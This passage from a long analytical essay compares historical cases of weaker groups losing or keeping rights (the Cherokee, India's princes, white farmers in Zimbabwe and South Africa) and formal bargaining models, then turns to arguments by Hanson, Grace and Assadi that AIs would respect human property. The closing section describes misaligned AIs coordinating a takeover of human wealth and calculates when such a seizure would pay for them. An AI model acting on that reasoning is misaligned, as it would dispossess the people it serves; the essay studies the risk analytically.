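Robert Remini, Jackson's biographer, argued that removal made the southern frontier secure and even saved the tribes from destruction. Claudio Saunt disagrees in *Unworthy Republic* (2020). He treats removal as a costly choice that Congress nearly rejected, and describes how slaveholders and Northern investors profited from it. Removal arguably also harmed the country as a whole. The related war to drive the Seminole out of Florida cost at least $30 million, and about 1,500 soldiers died in it. Opening Native land across the South to cotton also strengthened the slave states that later seceded.

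These views conflict less than they seem to, because they count different people's gains. Nearly every white man in Georgia could enter the land lottery of 1832. *Shocking Behavior* (2016), by the economists Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie, found that winners were still richer than losers in 1850, although their sons ended up no wealthier or better educated than the losers' sons. Georgia's voters got land almost free, while federal taxpayers and soldiers bore much of the burden. Removal could therefore be bad for the United States overall and still be good politics. If a group relies on the losses that harming it would cause, its safety depends partly on who would bear them.

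Georgia was also a fair test of the hopeful account of rights, in which the strong protect everyone's property because they need the law for their own. In 1810 the Supreme Court stopped the state from canceling fraudulent sales of western land, because later buyers had bought in good faith. Congress eventually set aside $5 million to settle those buyers' claims to land where Native people mostly still lived. This strong protection of property did not help the Cherokee. In 1823 the Court had put Native title in a separate category, as a right to occupy land that a nation could sell only to the federal government. No white bank held a mortgage on Cherokee land and no white family's deed depended on a Cherokee one, so the state could take the land without casting doubt on anyone else's property. Black farmers after 1877 were better placed in this respect, because they held the same kind of deed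 as everyone else.

The treaties regained some force much later. In *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020), the Supreme Court held that Congress had never abolished the reservation of the Creek, whom the army had also removed from the South. Oklahoma therefore could not prosecute a Native man for crimes committed on the reservation. An Oklahoma court applied the same rule to the Cherokee reservation in 2021.

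### India's princes

When Britain left India in 1947, more than 560 princes ruled about two-fifths of the land under British supervision. Some had armies, and several considered independence or joining Pakistan. Vallabhbhai Patel, the home minister, persuaded nearly all of them to join India and then to give up their powers. In return they kept their titles and private property, and the government promised the more important ones a privy purse, an annual tax-free payment that would pass to their heirs. The Maharaja of Mysore got 2.6 million rupees a year, and the ruler of tiny Katodia got 192 rupees. Article 291 of the 1950 constitution guaranteed the payments.

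In 1949 Patel told the assembly drafting India's constitution that the payments to the princes were a small price for a "bloodless revolution". He had to persuade the assembly because the princes had already handed over their states and soldiers, and had nothing left to withhold if India stopped paying.

The promise held for almost 22 years. By 1970 the purses cost about 48 million rupees a year, a trivial part of the budget. But several princes had backed opposition parties in the 1967 election, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was presenting herself as a champion of the poor against privilege. In September 1970 the lower house voted to abolish the purses. In the upper house the amendment got 149 votes to 75, a fraction of a vote short of the two-thirds it needed. The president, on the government's advice, then withdrew recognition from every prince, which ended the payments without an amendment.

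The princes sued, and in December 1970 the Supreme Court ruled for them by nine to two. Gandhi called an early election, won more than two-thirds of the seats in the lower house, and passed the amendment in December 1971. Its official statement of purpose described the purses as "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". That was accurate, because the princes had carried out their side of the bargain in the 1940s, and the government had no reason except honor to keep paying them.

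Cost cannot explain this failure, since India saved almost nothing. The failure fits the view that rights depend on belief, because Indian voters no longer thought princes deserved special treatment, and breaking the promise was popular. The princes' other rights mostly survived. They kept palaces, land and investments, though taxes and limits on landholding reduced them, and they could still vote and stand for office. Madhavrao Scindia of Gwalior, whose name is on the 1970 case, later became a government minister. As in the American South, the rights that survived mostly required the government to leave people alone, while the one that failed required it to act every year.

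### White farmers in Zimbabwe

The British-brokered Lancaster House agreement of 1979 ended a guerrilla war against white rule in Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. About 6,000 white farmers owned nearly 40 percent of the land, including most of the best. The new constitution let the government take only underused farmland for resettlement, and only if it paid promptly and adequately. For ten years, only a unanimous vote in the House of Assembly could change these terms. White voters also got 20 of the House's 100 seats for at least seven years, and Britain helped pay for farms that owners chose to sell.

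The protection expired in April 1990, and Parliament soon passed laws that allowed the state to take any rural land for "fair" payment. But the state took few farms over the next decade, so something other than the clause was protecting their owners. The farms earned much of the country's foreign currency and employed a large part of its workforce. White people had also mostly stayed out of politics, and Robert Mugabe's party faced no serious opponent.

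That changed in the late 1990s. Veterans of the guerrilla war demanded land, and in 1997 a new British government wrote that it did not accept a "special responsibility" to pay for it. In February 2000 voters rejected a draft constitution that would have let the state take farms without paying for the land. Many white farmers had supported the new opposition party with money and transport. Within days of the vote, veterans and ruling party supporters began to occupy farms, and in April Parliament amended the constitution to make Britain responsible for compensation. About 4,500 white farmers had land at the start of 2000, and a few hundred remained a decade later.

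The Supreme Court ruled against the government late in 2000. Veterans had already stormed the court building, and in 2001 the government forced the chief justice to retire early and raised the number of judges from five to eight. The new court approved the program. A constitutional amendment in 2005 transferred the listed farms to the state and barred owners from challenging the transfer in court.

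Mike Campbell, one of the farmers, turned to the tribunal of the Southern African Development Community, a group of neighboring states. It ruled in November 2008 that Zimbabwe had discriminated by race and owed compensation to Campbell and 77 others. Months earlier, attackers had abducted and beaten Campbell and his wife. Zimbabwe ignored the ruling. In 2010 the region's presidents suspended the tribunal, and they later decided that individuals should no longer be able to bring cases to it. The farmers won one small victory in South Africa, where the highest court let them force the sale of a house Zimbabwe owned in Cape Town to enforce an order for legal costs. In 2020 Zimbabwe agreed to pay $3.5 billion for the farms' buildings and other improvements, though not for the land. The first cash payment, in 2025, was about $3 million.

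The seizures did enormous damage: farm exports collapsed, and the economy shrank for most of a decade. This damage was predictable, but it didn't make protecting the farms in Mugabe's interest, because he risked losing an election. Taking the farms let him reward his supporters with land and break up an organized group that was funding his opponents, while ordinary Zimbabweans bore most of the harm. The farmers' wealth gave them leverage over the economy, but it also made them worth robbing, and using it in politics made them a threat.

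### White property in South Africa

White South Africans gave up political power in 1994 and kept most of their wealth. In a government land audit published in 2017, they owned 72 percent of the farmland held by individuals, although they were about 8 percent of the population. Section 25 of the 1996 constitution allows expropriation only under a general law, for a public purpose or in the public interest (which includes land reform), and with "just and equitable" compensation. To set the amount, a court weighs the land's market value against other factors, including how the owner acquired it and what the state invested in it.

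Unlike the Lancaster House clause, section 25 does not expire. Amending it takes two-thirds of the National Assembly and the support of six of the nine provinces. In December 2021 the African National Congress (ANC), which had governed since 1994, tried to amend it to allow expropriation without payment, but got only 204 of the 267 votes it needed. The left-wing Economic Freedom Fighters voted against the bill because they wanted the state to hold all land.

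#### The Expropriation Act

The ANC then used an ordinary law, the Expropriation Act, which President Cyril Ramaphosa signed in December 2024. The act gives examples of cases in which "nil compensation" may be just and equitable, including land that the owner has abandoned or is holding unused until its price rises. A court would still have to consider all the circumstances. UCT's *Does the New Expropriation Act 13 of 2024 address Historical Inequalities* (2025) describes this list as guidance on applying section 25, and finds that the act still does too little to correct past injustice or widen access to land.

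The state has not taken any property under the act, because it is not in force. The legal scholar Ngcukaitobi (2025) pointed out in *Expropriation Act* that the president had set no starting date and had not made clear why. He had still not set one more than a year after the signing, according to Moonstone's *SCA’s property rights ruling has lessons for new expropriation law*.

Meanwhile three groups challenged the Expropriation Act in court: AfriForum, a lobby group that mainly represents Afrikaners; the Institute of Race Relations, a liberal think tank; and the Democratic Alliance, which has governed in coalition with the ANC since the ANC lost its majority in 2024. Three judges heard five days of argument in August 2026 (Hawker (2026), in *Unpacked*). AfriForum argued that section 25 has no category of expropriation without compensation (Nemakonde (2026), in *Expropriation Act case*).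 The state's lawyers replied that the challengers were misreading the section by relying on dictionary definitions. The Association for Rural Advancement, a land rights group, joined the defense (Legal Resources Centre, *AFRA Defends the Constitutionality of the Expropriation Act in Landmark Court Challenge*).

The president had already conceded part of the case in 2025, when he told the court that some clauses "in error" let the state expropriate land before the owner could challenge it (The Common Sense, *Expropriation Act is Unconstitutional*, 2025). At the hearing his lawyers asked the judges to fix the wording. The Democratic Alliance minister whose department would carry out the act did not defend it, and the judges asked why (SABC News, *Macpherson quizzed about failure to file papers in Expropriation case*). His party declared a formal dispute with the ANC over the act that same week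 (Diarra, *Wrangle Over Expropriation Act Risks Sinking South Africa’s Government of National Unity*, 2026). The hearing ended on August 7 without a ruling. The judges postponed the case until later in the year, according to the Daily Friend, which belongs to the Institute of Race Relations.

The act soon drew foreign pressure. In 2025 President Donald Trump cut off American aid to South Africa, citing the act and South Africa's case accusing Israel of genocide. The United States had allocated more than $400 million to the country in 2023, most of it for health care, according to the Mail & Guardian. South Africa did not repeal the act in response. The cut may have made Ramaphosa slower to bring it into force, but the domestic lawsuits were reason enough to wait.

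#### Why South Africa has differed from Zimbabwe

White South Africans have far more leverage than Zimbabwe's white farmers had. They make up a larger share of the population, and they hold much of the country's capital and professional skill, both of which can leave the country. The party most of them vote for has seats in the cabinet. South Africa's politicians also saw what happened when Zimbabwe seized white-owned farms.

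Leverage explains only part of the difference, though. South African governments usually obey the courts, and judges enforce property rights in ordinary disputes. For example, Bizcommunity's *SCA denies Tshwane's land expropriation bid, enforces eviction order* reports that in 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal stopped the city of Tshwane from expropriating land to get out of an eviction order. Section 25 also protects Black homeowners and people who received land through land reform. The Institute of Race Relations has argued that the act's nil-compensation clauses could apply to those new owners. When Helen Zille announced the Democratic Alliance's challenge, she recalled that the apartheid government had used similar powers to drive communities off their land.

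The hopeful account would predict this, because section 25 is hard to weaken for one group alone. But white leverage, obedient courts and a widely shared right could each explain why white property has stayed safe in South Africa, and we cannot tell from this case which of them has protected it.

### The cases side by side

| Group | Leverage when the right was tested | Outside enforcer | Kind of right | Years it held |
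|---|---|---|---|---|
| African men at the Cape | About 11,000 votes | Britain, until 1931 | Vote | 83 (1853–1936) |
| Coloured men at the Cape | Enough votes to swing some seats | None after 1931 | Vote | 103 (1853–1956) |
| Cherokee | Very little after 1815 | None | Land, self-government | 47 (1791–1838) |
| India's princes | Some popularity with voters | None | Annual payment, title | 22 (1950–1971) |
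| White farmers in Zimbabwe | Exports, jobs, money for the opposition | Britain, weakly; a regional tribunal | Land | 20 (1980–2000) |
| White South Africans | Capital, skills, votes, a party in government | Foreign governments and investors, weakly | Property | 32 so far (since 1994) |

Four of the five groups that lost their rights had first won in a high court. The Cape's African voters went to court only after losing their rights in 1936, and they lost the case. The ruling came six years before the loss for the Cherokee, four years for Coloured voters and one year for the princes. In Zimbabwe, the seizures of white farmers' land continued despite the ruling. In the American South, the Supreme Court had usually ruled against Black litigants. These cases suggest that better rulings would have delayed the loss of their rights rather than prevented it. The length of the delay depended on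 what the government was willing to do to the court. South Africa's rulers took four years because they wanted to be able to say that they had followed the constitution, which mattered much less to Mugabe.

Property was no safer than the vote. The Cape franchise lasted much longer than the Cherokee's land or the Zimbabwean farms, whereas in the South after 1877, Black people's property rights outlasted their voting rights. How much others stood to gain by taking the property may explain the difference. Black Southerners owned small farms, scattered among white ones, and taking them would have enriched few people. The Cherokee homeland and the white farms were large, valuable and easy to identify, and politicians could offer them to thousands of supporters.

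No outside enforcer made much difference. Britain never had to use its veto over the Cape franchise, and gave it up five years before South Africa's Parliament removed the African voters. Zimbabwe's neighbors closed the tribunal rather than confront Mugabe. In both cases the enforcer had its own reasons to stay on good terms with the government it was supposed to restrain.

### How the choice of cases could mislead

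People remember these cases because something dramatic happened. When a weak group keeps its rights, there is no removal, court battle or date to remember, so a list that a historian draws up from memory will contain too many failures. Writers can also pick cases from such a list to suit an argument, and Assadi has discussed the Cherokee and the princes in the debate about AI and human property.

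The cases are also less independent than they look. All four countries inherited British law. Four of the six rows in the table come from southern Africa, including two from the Cape. People in the later disputes knew about the earlier ones, and the constitution that protects white South Africans' property was in part a reaction to what Parliament had done to the Cape's voters.

The number of years can also mislead. South Africa's 32 years are not over, and by 1999 white farmers in Zimbabwe had had 19 years of mostly secure property. Hindsight can also distort judgments of a group's leverage. Before 2000, the Zimbabwean farmers' exports would probably have looked like strong protection.

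Other cases would have made the table look more favorable. Germany's former princes lost their thrones in 1918. In a referendum in June 1926, 14.5 million Germans voted to take the princes' property without compensation, but the proposal needed about 20 million votes, and the princes later settled with the state governments and kept much of what they owned. The Åland Islands, between Finland and Sweden, have some 30,000 people, who mostly speak Swedish, and no army. In 1921 the League of Nations awarded the islands to Finland on condition that it protect the islanders' language, self-government and ownership of their land. The League dissolved in 1946, but Finland has kept these promises for more than a century and has added to the islands' powers. The islanders have a little leverage because Finland has always wanted good relations with Sweden, but nobody has been in a position to force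 Finland to comply for eighty years.

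## Formal models of when a stronger group keeps its promises

India's broken promise to its princes is what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break its promise and cannot bind itself now. It is hard to tell from historical cases alone how much power a group can lose before a promise to it fails. Researchers also study this question with formal models, which reduce a conflict to a few players, each of whom does whatever gives it the best outcome.

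### Promises to a group that is losing power

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen at all. Fighting destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on the terms the war would have produced. One of his answers is that they may not be able to trust each other to keep such an agreement once the balance of power changes.

In his model, a rising side and a declining side divide a benefit worth 1 each year, forever. Each year the rising side demands a share, and the declining side accepts or fights. If they fight, the winner takes the whole benefit from then on, and both sides suffer a one-time loss. The rising side would win a fight this year with probability p₁ and in any later year with a higher probability, p₂. Both sides value a gain next year at a fraction δ of the same gain this year. They know each other's strength and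 motives perfectly.

From the second year on, the rising side will demand as much as it can without starting a fight, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ), where c is the declining side's cost of fighting. The declining side can see this coming. Even if it gets everything in the first year, it will prefer to fight immediately whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Suppose that δ is 0.9, fighting costs each side 1, and the rising side's chance of winning will go from 30 percent to 80 percent. The left side of the inequality is 0.42 and the right side is 0.01, so the declining side fights. Receiving 1 every year is worth 10 in total, so fighting now for a 70 percent chance of that is worth 7 minus the cost of 1, or 6. Accepting is worth at most 1.9, because the declining side would get at most 1 this year and 0.1 in each later year.

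Both sides would have preferred a permanent split that gave the declining side 0.7 a year over a war. That split is worth 7 to the declining side and 3 to the rising side, which can expect only 2 from a war. But in the second year the rising side could demand 0.9 instead of the agreed 0.3, and nobody could stop it. Fearon's declining side fights because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it expects an attack.

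Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* derives a more general condition. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the two sides together gain by not fighting. Such a shift must be large and sudden, which Powell acknowledges may seem implausible, since a group that is losing power can usually put more of its resources into arms.

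Slow shifts in power may matter more for legal rights. With the numbers above, the rising side can keep the peace as long as its chance of winning grows by no more than about four percentage points a year, because each year it can offer the declining side enough to make waiting worthwhile. After about thirteen years, the rising side has an 80 percent chance of winning. The declining side then gets the same 0.1 a year that it would have fought to avoid if the shift had been sudden, even though fighting was not the better choice in any of those years.

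#### The freed people and the planters

The model predicts that the freed people would lose rights without fighting a war. Without the army they had little chance of winning, and trying would have brought terrible losses. The Democrats who took over South Carolina and Louisiana in 1877, Wade Hampton and Francis Nicholls, had promised President Hayes that they would protect Black citizens' rights. By Fearon's logic, that promise would protect only the rights that Black Southerners could still punish the Democrats for denying. They could still withhold their labor, which may partly explain why their freedom to change employers was more secure than their vote.

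The model also fits white Southerners, who had reason to expect that their power would decline if Black voting became established. Powell shows that the same condition explains coups in earlier work by Acemoglu and Robinson. A government of the poor would like to prevent a coup by promising the rich low taxes, but the rich know that the promise will lapse once they can no longer threaten a coup, so they stage one while they can. Coups are more likely in bad times, when the government has less to offer immediately. Mississippi's Democrats overthrew a Republican government in 1875, during a depression, and high taxes were among their complaints. But Democrats also wanted white supremacy for its own sake, which a tax cut could not have given them.

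In 1998 Fearon applied the commitment problem to ethnic minorities in new states, such as the Serbs of Croatia. These minorities may rebel early because the majority's promises will be less credible once the new state has built up its army. Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* places this argument alongside Acemoglu and Robinson's work on promises of redistribution.

An outside enforcer can hold the stronger group to its promises if both sides expect the enforcer to stay. Lake and Rothchild (1996), in *Containing Fear*, warn that an intervention the parties expect to fade soon "may be worse than no intervention at all". In the South, federal protection encouraged Black men to hold office and join militias, then left them exposed to revenge when it ended. But the occupation also produced amendments and schools that outlasted it, so calling it worse than no intervention goes too far.

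Another solution Fearon mentions is for the rising side to give up some sources of its new strength. Thaddeus Stevens's plan to break up the plantations would have had this effect, as long as the freed people could keep the land.

### When citizens can protect each other

Some promises are self-enforcing, meaning they hold without an outside enforcer because the powerful would lose more than they gained by breaking them. Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens, who can punish a ruler for violations only if they act together.

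The game has a ruler and two groups, A and B. The ruler decides whether to violate one group's rights. Each group then decides whether to resist, which lowers its payoff by 1. The ruler loses power only if both groups resist. The table shows what each player gets in a year when B is the target. The numbers are illustrative, not Weingast's.

| What happens | Ruler | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
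| Ruler respects both groups' rights | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Ruler takes from B, and nobody resists | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Ruler takes from B, and only B resists | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Ruler takes from B, and only A resists | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Ruler takes from B, and both resist | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Ruler takes from B and gives A a share, and nobody resists | 4 | 9 | 5 |

If the players meet only once, B loses. Group A gets 8 by staying out and 7 by resisting, whatever B does. B would therefore have to resist alone and end up with 4, so it gives in and keeps 5.

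When the game repeats every year, joint resistance becomes possible. Suppose each group expects the other to resist any violation, and also expects that a group that stands aside will get no help when it is the target. With next year again worth 0.9 of this year, A gets 7 now and 8 in every later year if it helps B, which is worth 79 in total. If it stands aside, it gets 8 now but only 5 in every later year, because the ruler starts taking from A instead. That totals 53, so A helps. The ruler can predict this, so it leaves both groups alone.

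An alliance between the ruler and A is just as stable. The ruler takes 3 from B every year and passes 1 of it to A. This gives A 9 a year, worth 90 in total, so A would lose by helping B, and B cannot win alone. The ruler keeps paying because A could join B against him if he stopped. A's rights are secure in both outcomes. The payoffs don't determine which outcome a society will reach, so the model is better at explaining why each outcome lasts than at predicting which one will happen.

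A written constitution can help citizens resist together by serving as a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to do so. Groups often disagree about what counts as a violation, and a public text can give them a shared definition. (Some writers later argued that AI systems would settle on existing property law for a similar reason.) But a text cannot do much against the alliance between the ruler and A, because A already knows that the ruler is violating B's rights and is paid to accept it.

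Dragu and Polborn extend the argument to the officials who must carry out a violation. Refusing an order is much less risky for an official if most of his colleagues also refuse. If everyone knows what human rights law forbids, each official can better predict what the others will do. Around 1900, officials' expectations of one another hurt Black voters. An Alabama registrar could be confident that other registrars were also rejecting Black applicants and that no jury would convict him for doing so.

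A ruler's promises to his own supporters can be credible even when he is free to ignore everyone else. Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that supporters will trust a leader if they can jointly judge how he treats each of them and withdraw their support together if he cheats one. This arrangement is a kind of constitutional government, but it protects only those who take part in the judging. The white primary similarly gave white Democrats a regular way to punish their leaders while keeping Black voters out.

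#### Poor whites as the other group

In the South, the ruler can represent Democratic leaders, A poorer white voters, and B Black voters. In North Carolina, the two groups joined forces through an alliance of Republicans and Populists, which Democrats broke with violence and appeals to white solidarity. In national politics, Northern voters were in A's position. They paid for enforcement and had little reason to fear that Mississippi's Democrats would target them next.

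The model does less well at explaining why many poor white men also lost the vote after 1890. It implies that they could have turned to Black voters for help, but most Black men had already lost the vote by then and could offer little. The game assumes that the groups' strength stays the same from year to year, but taking the vote from B also deprives A of its ally. A group that accepts payment to stand aside may therefore give up more than it realizes.

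The other evidence is from Maryland, where voters in 1911 rejected a property test that applied only to nonwhite citizens. The model implies that most white voters should have accepted the test, since they had little to fear from it. White Republicans may have wanted to keep their Black allies' votes, which is consistent with the model. Some white voters may have rejected the test because they thought it was wrong, a motive the model does not include.

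### How an elite can lose the law and keep its power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, ask why an economy may stay much the same after poor people get the vote. In their model, an elite that loses formal power invests more in actual power, through lobbying, bribery, control of parties or armed force.

Suppose 100 planters employ 2,000 workers, who each produce $100 worth of crops a year. If planters compete freely for labor, wages rise to $100 and planters make nothing. If planters can hold down wages through law and intimidation, output falls by a tenth, and workers get half of what remains, or $45 each. Each planter then makes $900 a year from controlling politics, while each worker would gain $55 from ending that control. A worker who pays for political organizing bears the whole cost but receives a tiny part of the benefit, so in the model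 only the planters spend money on politics.

Each dollar they spend buys one unit of power. The workers' power depends partly on luck, since large groups don't always manage to organize. The right to vote adds a fixed amount to it, say 500 units. Whichever side has more power sets the labor rules for the year and decides whether workers can vote next year.

Planters spend until another dollar would no longer improve their chance of winning by enough to be worth it. Winning is worth the same to them whether or not workers can currently vote, so they aim for the same chance of winning in both cases. When workers get the vote, each planter's spending therefore rises by

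η ÷ (φM)

where η is the power that the vote gives workers, φ is the power that a dollar buys, and M is the number of planters. Here that is 500 ÷ (1 × 100), or $5. If each planter spent $2 a year before, he now spends $7, and the planters win exactly as often as they did when workers couldn't vote. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance. The vote is real, and workers will sometimes win, but they would have won just as often without it.

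This exact result depends on special assumptions, above all that a dollar buys as much power in a democracy as it did before. If it buys less, the vote helps workers, although the planters' extra spending cancels part of the benefit.

Oddly, the model also implies that giving voters more power makes the elite win more often, up to a point, because the elite has more to fear from democracy and spends more to end it. The elite may stop trying only when voters' advantage is very large. If an elite can change labor law more easily than it can abolish elections, the country may stay democratic for a long time while its labor laws favor the elite even more often than they would without elections. Acemoglu and Robinson call this captured democracy.

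#### Reforms that last

Acemoglu and Robinson's *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas* uses the economic history of the South as the main illustration of its model. After the Civil War, planters kept their land and still had many ways to control politics. Acemoglu and Robinson compare the South with England after the revolution of 1688, when Parliament gained power over the king and the country also abolished old trading monopolies. The model suggests that expanding the vote works best alongside measures that reduce what the elite can gain from controlling politics, or that make its money and violence less effective.

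The changes of the 1960s fit this account well. The Voting Rights Act made it harder for local elites to use the registrar's office or a new election rule against Black voters. Landowners also had less to gain from controlling workers, since machines picked nearly all Southern cotton by the end of the decade and millions of Black people had left the region. The model would predict that the vote was safer in 1970 than in 1870 even if white opinion had not changed. But white opinion had changed, so the fit does not show that the economic changes were enough by themselves.

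Invariance is too strong a description of the South after emancipation. Freed people escaped gang labor, and many Black farmers came to own land. A partial offset fits the evidence better, and the model predicts one under most of its assumptions. The prediction that ordinary people devote no resources to politics fits even less well. Black Southerners organized militias, parties and lawsuits at great personal risk, and Jackson Giles sued when he could have waited for someone else to do so.

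### Rights with organizations behind them

In *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020), law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg tested whether constitutional rights change what governments do. They compared countries that had written a particular right into their constitutions with similar countries that had not. Governments were somewhat better at respecting the rights to form unions, form political parties and practice a religion where the constitution included them. The study found no such difference for rights that people mostly use as individuals, such as free speech, freedom of movement and protection from torture.

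Chilton and Versteeg argue that unions, parties and churches have members, money and leaders, and a strong reason to defend the right they need in order to exist. A person whom the police torture may have no such defender. Chilton and Versteeg do not think organizations are always enough, and they expect a determined government to get its way eventually.

A country with strong unions is probably more likely both to put union rights in its constitution and to respect them, and comparing similar countries cannot fully remove this bias. The same should be true of countries that care about free speech, yet putting free speech in the constitution made no detectable difference. The contrast between the two kinds of rights is therefore more convincing than the size of the effect for either one.

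Organizations also help explain what the formal models leave out. A union can collect a small payment from every worker when no single worker has a reason to pay, and it can assure each member that others will resist too. In 1956 Alabama obtained a court order that stopped the NAACP from operating in the state. The association took the dispute to the US Supreme Court four times before it could return in 1964. Giles had a secret backer but no organization that strong.

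White lenders and landowners relied on the same deeds as Black farmers, which may be why Black farmers' land rights lasted without much organization of this kind. So the case doesn't necessarily contradict Chilton and Versteeg, because the people with a stake in a right and the means to defend it don't have to be the ones who need it most.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a person who keeps a promise because breaking it would be wrong, and this is partly deliberate. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) explains how ordinary people could uphold law by punishing violators together, without assuming that anyone is predisposed to obey. If a rule would hold among people who care only about themselves, it does not depend on their goodwill. But a rule that would fail among such people may still hold among real people.

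To add belief in B's rights to the game in the table, suppose that A loses m, on top of any material loss, whenever it stands by while the ruler takes from B. If A expects B to resist, A will join the resistance whenever m is greater than 1, even if the game is never repeated. If the ruler offers A a share, m has to be greater than 2. So a moderate belief in other people's rights can protect them when resistance requires little sacrifice, but fail when it requires more or the bribe gets larger. Northern support for enforcement in the 1870s followed roughly this course, since many voters who approved of prosecuting the Klan in 1871 were unwilling to keep paying for it every year.

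Moral feeling can also favor the violation. If A's members enjoy seeing B lose, m is negative, and the ruler does not need to pay them. This may help explain why so many poor white men in Alabama voted for a constitution that later took away their own right to vote. Lake and Rothchild describe a similar role for emotions, historical memories and myths in ethnic conflict, where they make existing fears worse.

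Belief, like leverage, has to be measured separately from the rights it is supposed to explain, so adding m does not solve the problem of evidence. Opinion surveys can measure belief, but they began too late for most of this history. The models also treat beliefs as fixed, although freed people's service as soldiers changed many Northerners' views about what freed people deserved.

The models also leave out conflict within the stronger group. Fearon explicitly sets aside wars that leaders start because they get the benefits while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. The removal of the Cherokee and the seizure of Zimbabwe's farms both divided gains and losses this way. A model that treats the stronger group as a single actor bearing all its own losses would have made Zimbabwe's white farmers look much safer than they were.

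Fearon's model has trouble explaining why Finland kept its promises to the Åland Islands, because the islanders could not have fought back if Finland had broken them. Weingast's model might explain it through the Swedish speakers on the mainland, whose own party has often been in government. If they judged their own safety by how Finland treated Åland, Finnish leaders had a selfish reason to keep their word. The simpler explanation is that most Finns think the promises should be kept, and both explanations could be true.

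## 2009 to 2026: the argument that AIs would respect human property to protect their own

If AI systems do nearly all work better than people and hold most of the world's wealth and weapons, humans will be in nearly the same position as Hume's weak creatures, with possessions but no means of defending them. The usual worry is that AIs will be misaligned, meaning that their goals will differ from those their makers or users intend, and most people who work on this problem want to give AIs better goals. Since 2009 a few writers have argued that humans could be safe even among AIs that don't care about them, as long as both live under the same property law.

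The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that AIs would respect human property to protect their own. He had asked his students what sort of robots they would want in the future, and most wanted weak ones that were easy to kill. Experts at a workshop mostly agreed that robots needed the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed the point. People who have to move to another country, he wrote, look for a place where they can prosper and where the law keeps theft and violence in check. They don't look for one with sickly inhabitants or choose by comparing surveys of national values.

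In the long run, Hanson expected humans to be more like people choosing where to retire. Robots would have little use for human skills, but humans could live on what they owned, and the world would be so rich that even a modest income would buy a comfortable life. This depended on robots applying the same law to humans that they used to keep the peace among themselves. But countries often have separate rules for foreigners, and Hanson did not explain why robots would not have separate rules for humans.

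### When robbing the weak is a bad bargain

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, at first doubted Hanson's claim and then supplied much of the missing explanation. She thinks law in a large group works as an advance commitment by all the members to side with the victim, so an attacker has to be stronger than the whole group. A powerful AI facing a single human would gain by taking his property as soon as it could put it to better use, but Grace thinks this picture is misleading because it leaves out everyone else.

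The members have selfish reasons to keep this commitment. An AI that wanted to rob humans would first have to recruit members who together hold most of the power, and any AI it approached might report it. A successful robbery would also set a precedent for robbing the weakest members, and many of the robbers should expect to be robbed next, now that the group is smaller. The strongest AIs might feel safe, but they would still need weaker AIs to make up a majority.

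A simple calculation, which is not Grace's, shows how likely the next robbery has to be. Suppose humans own a share h of all wealth, and AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each AI's wealth then grows by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − h). Suppose the seizure also adds a probability q that the AI will later lose everything in the same way. On average, the seizure pays only if

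(1 − q) ÷ (1 − h) > 1

which means that q has to be smaller than h. If humans own 1 percent of everything, a 2 percent risk of being next is enough to deter the AIs. If humans own half, the risk has to be at least 50 percent. The temptation is therefore greatest while humans still own a lot, although they would probably also have more leverage then. But if AIs are certain that the seizures will stop with humans, q is zero, and robbing humans pays however little they own.

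Grace saw that AIs may regard robbing humans as a special case if an obvious boundary separates the victims from everyone else and no similar boundary divides the rest. She therefore hoped for many different kinds of robots, including mixtures of robot and human, and thought it would be terrible to put robots and humans under separate laws.

She also pointed out that three agents with as much power as everyone else combined could organize a takeover more easily than millions could. So it matters how AIs are counted. A million copies of one model may all have the same goals, and would then count as a single agent for this purpose.

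Grace suggested judging how well law protects people without the help of sympathy by looking at groups the majority would not mind robbing, such as hated minorities. She thought law still protected these groups a good deal, but said she had not looked into it extensively.

### Assadi's version

Guive Assadi gives the fullest version of this argument in *The case for AI property rights*, an essay he last edited in January 2026. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He wants AIs to be able to earn wages, make contracts and own anything a person can own. He would give these rights only to AIs whose goals stay fairly consistent across situations, and he did not think the models of the time met that condition. Humans could no longer own AIs, but could still own land, data centers and the companies that build AIs.

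AIs that own property would lose something if property stopped being secure. Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to have property rights, but they expect trade between humans and AIs to keep the peace. Assadi's argument has to hold even when human labor is worthless.

Assadi thinks it would work for many misaligned AIs. A standard example is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would prefer to own the whole world, but if it could not win a revolution alone, it might get more paperclips by working, investing and buying them. He also denies that respect for property comes from human nature. Hunter-gatherers often make a skilled hunter share his kill, and sometimes murder one who keeps refusing. If people came to accept large differences in property because secure ownership was useful, AIs could do the same.

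Assadi's main illustration is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. He grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they leave Alaska alone mainly because seizing its property would make everyone else wonder who was next. People would work and invest less, and there would be less to buy.

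As evidence that this happens, Assadi cites War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy in Russia from 1918 to 1921. They nationalized industry without compensation, seized crops from peasants and banned private trade. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a February 2026 podcast episode, he told the interviewer Daniel Filan that industrial output had fallen by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, and that Moscow and what is now St. Petersburg had lost almost 60 percent of their people. He acknowledges in his essay that Russia was also in a civil war, which must account for part of the collapse.

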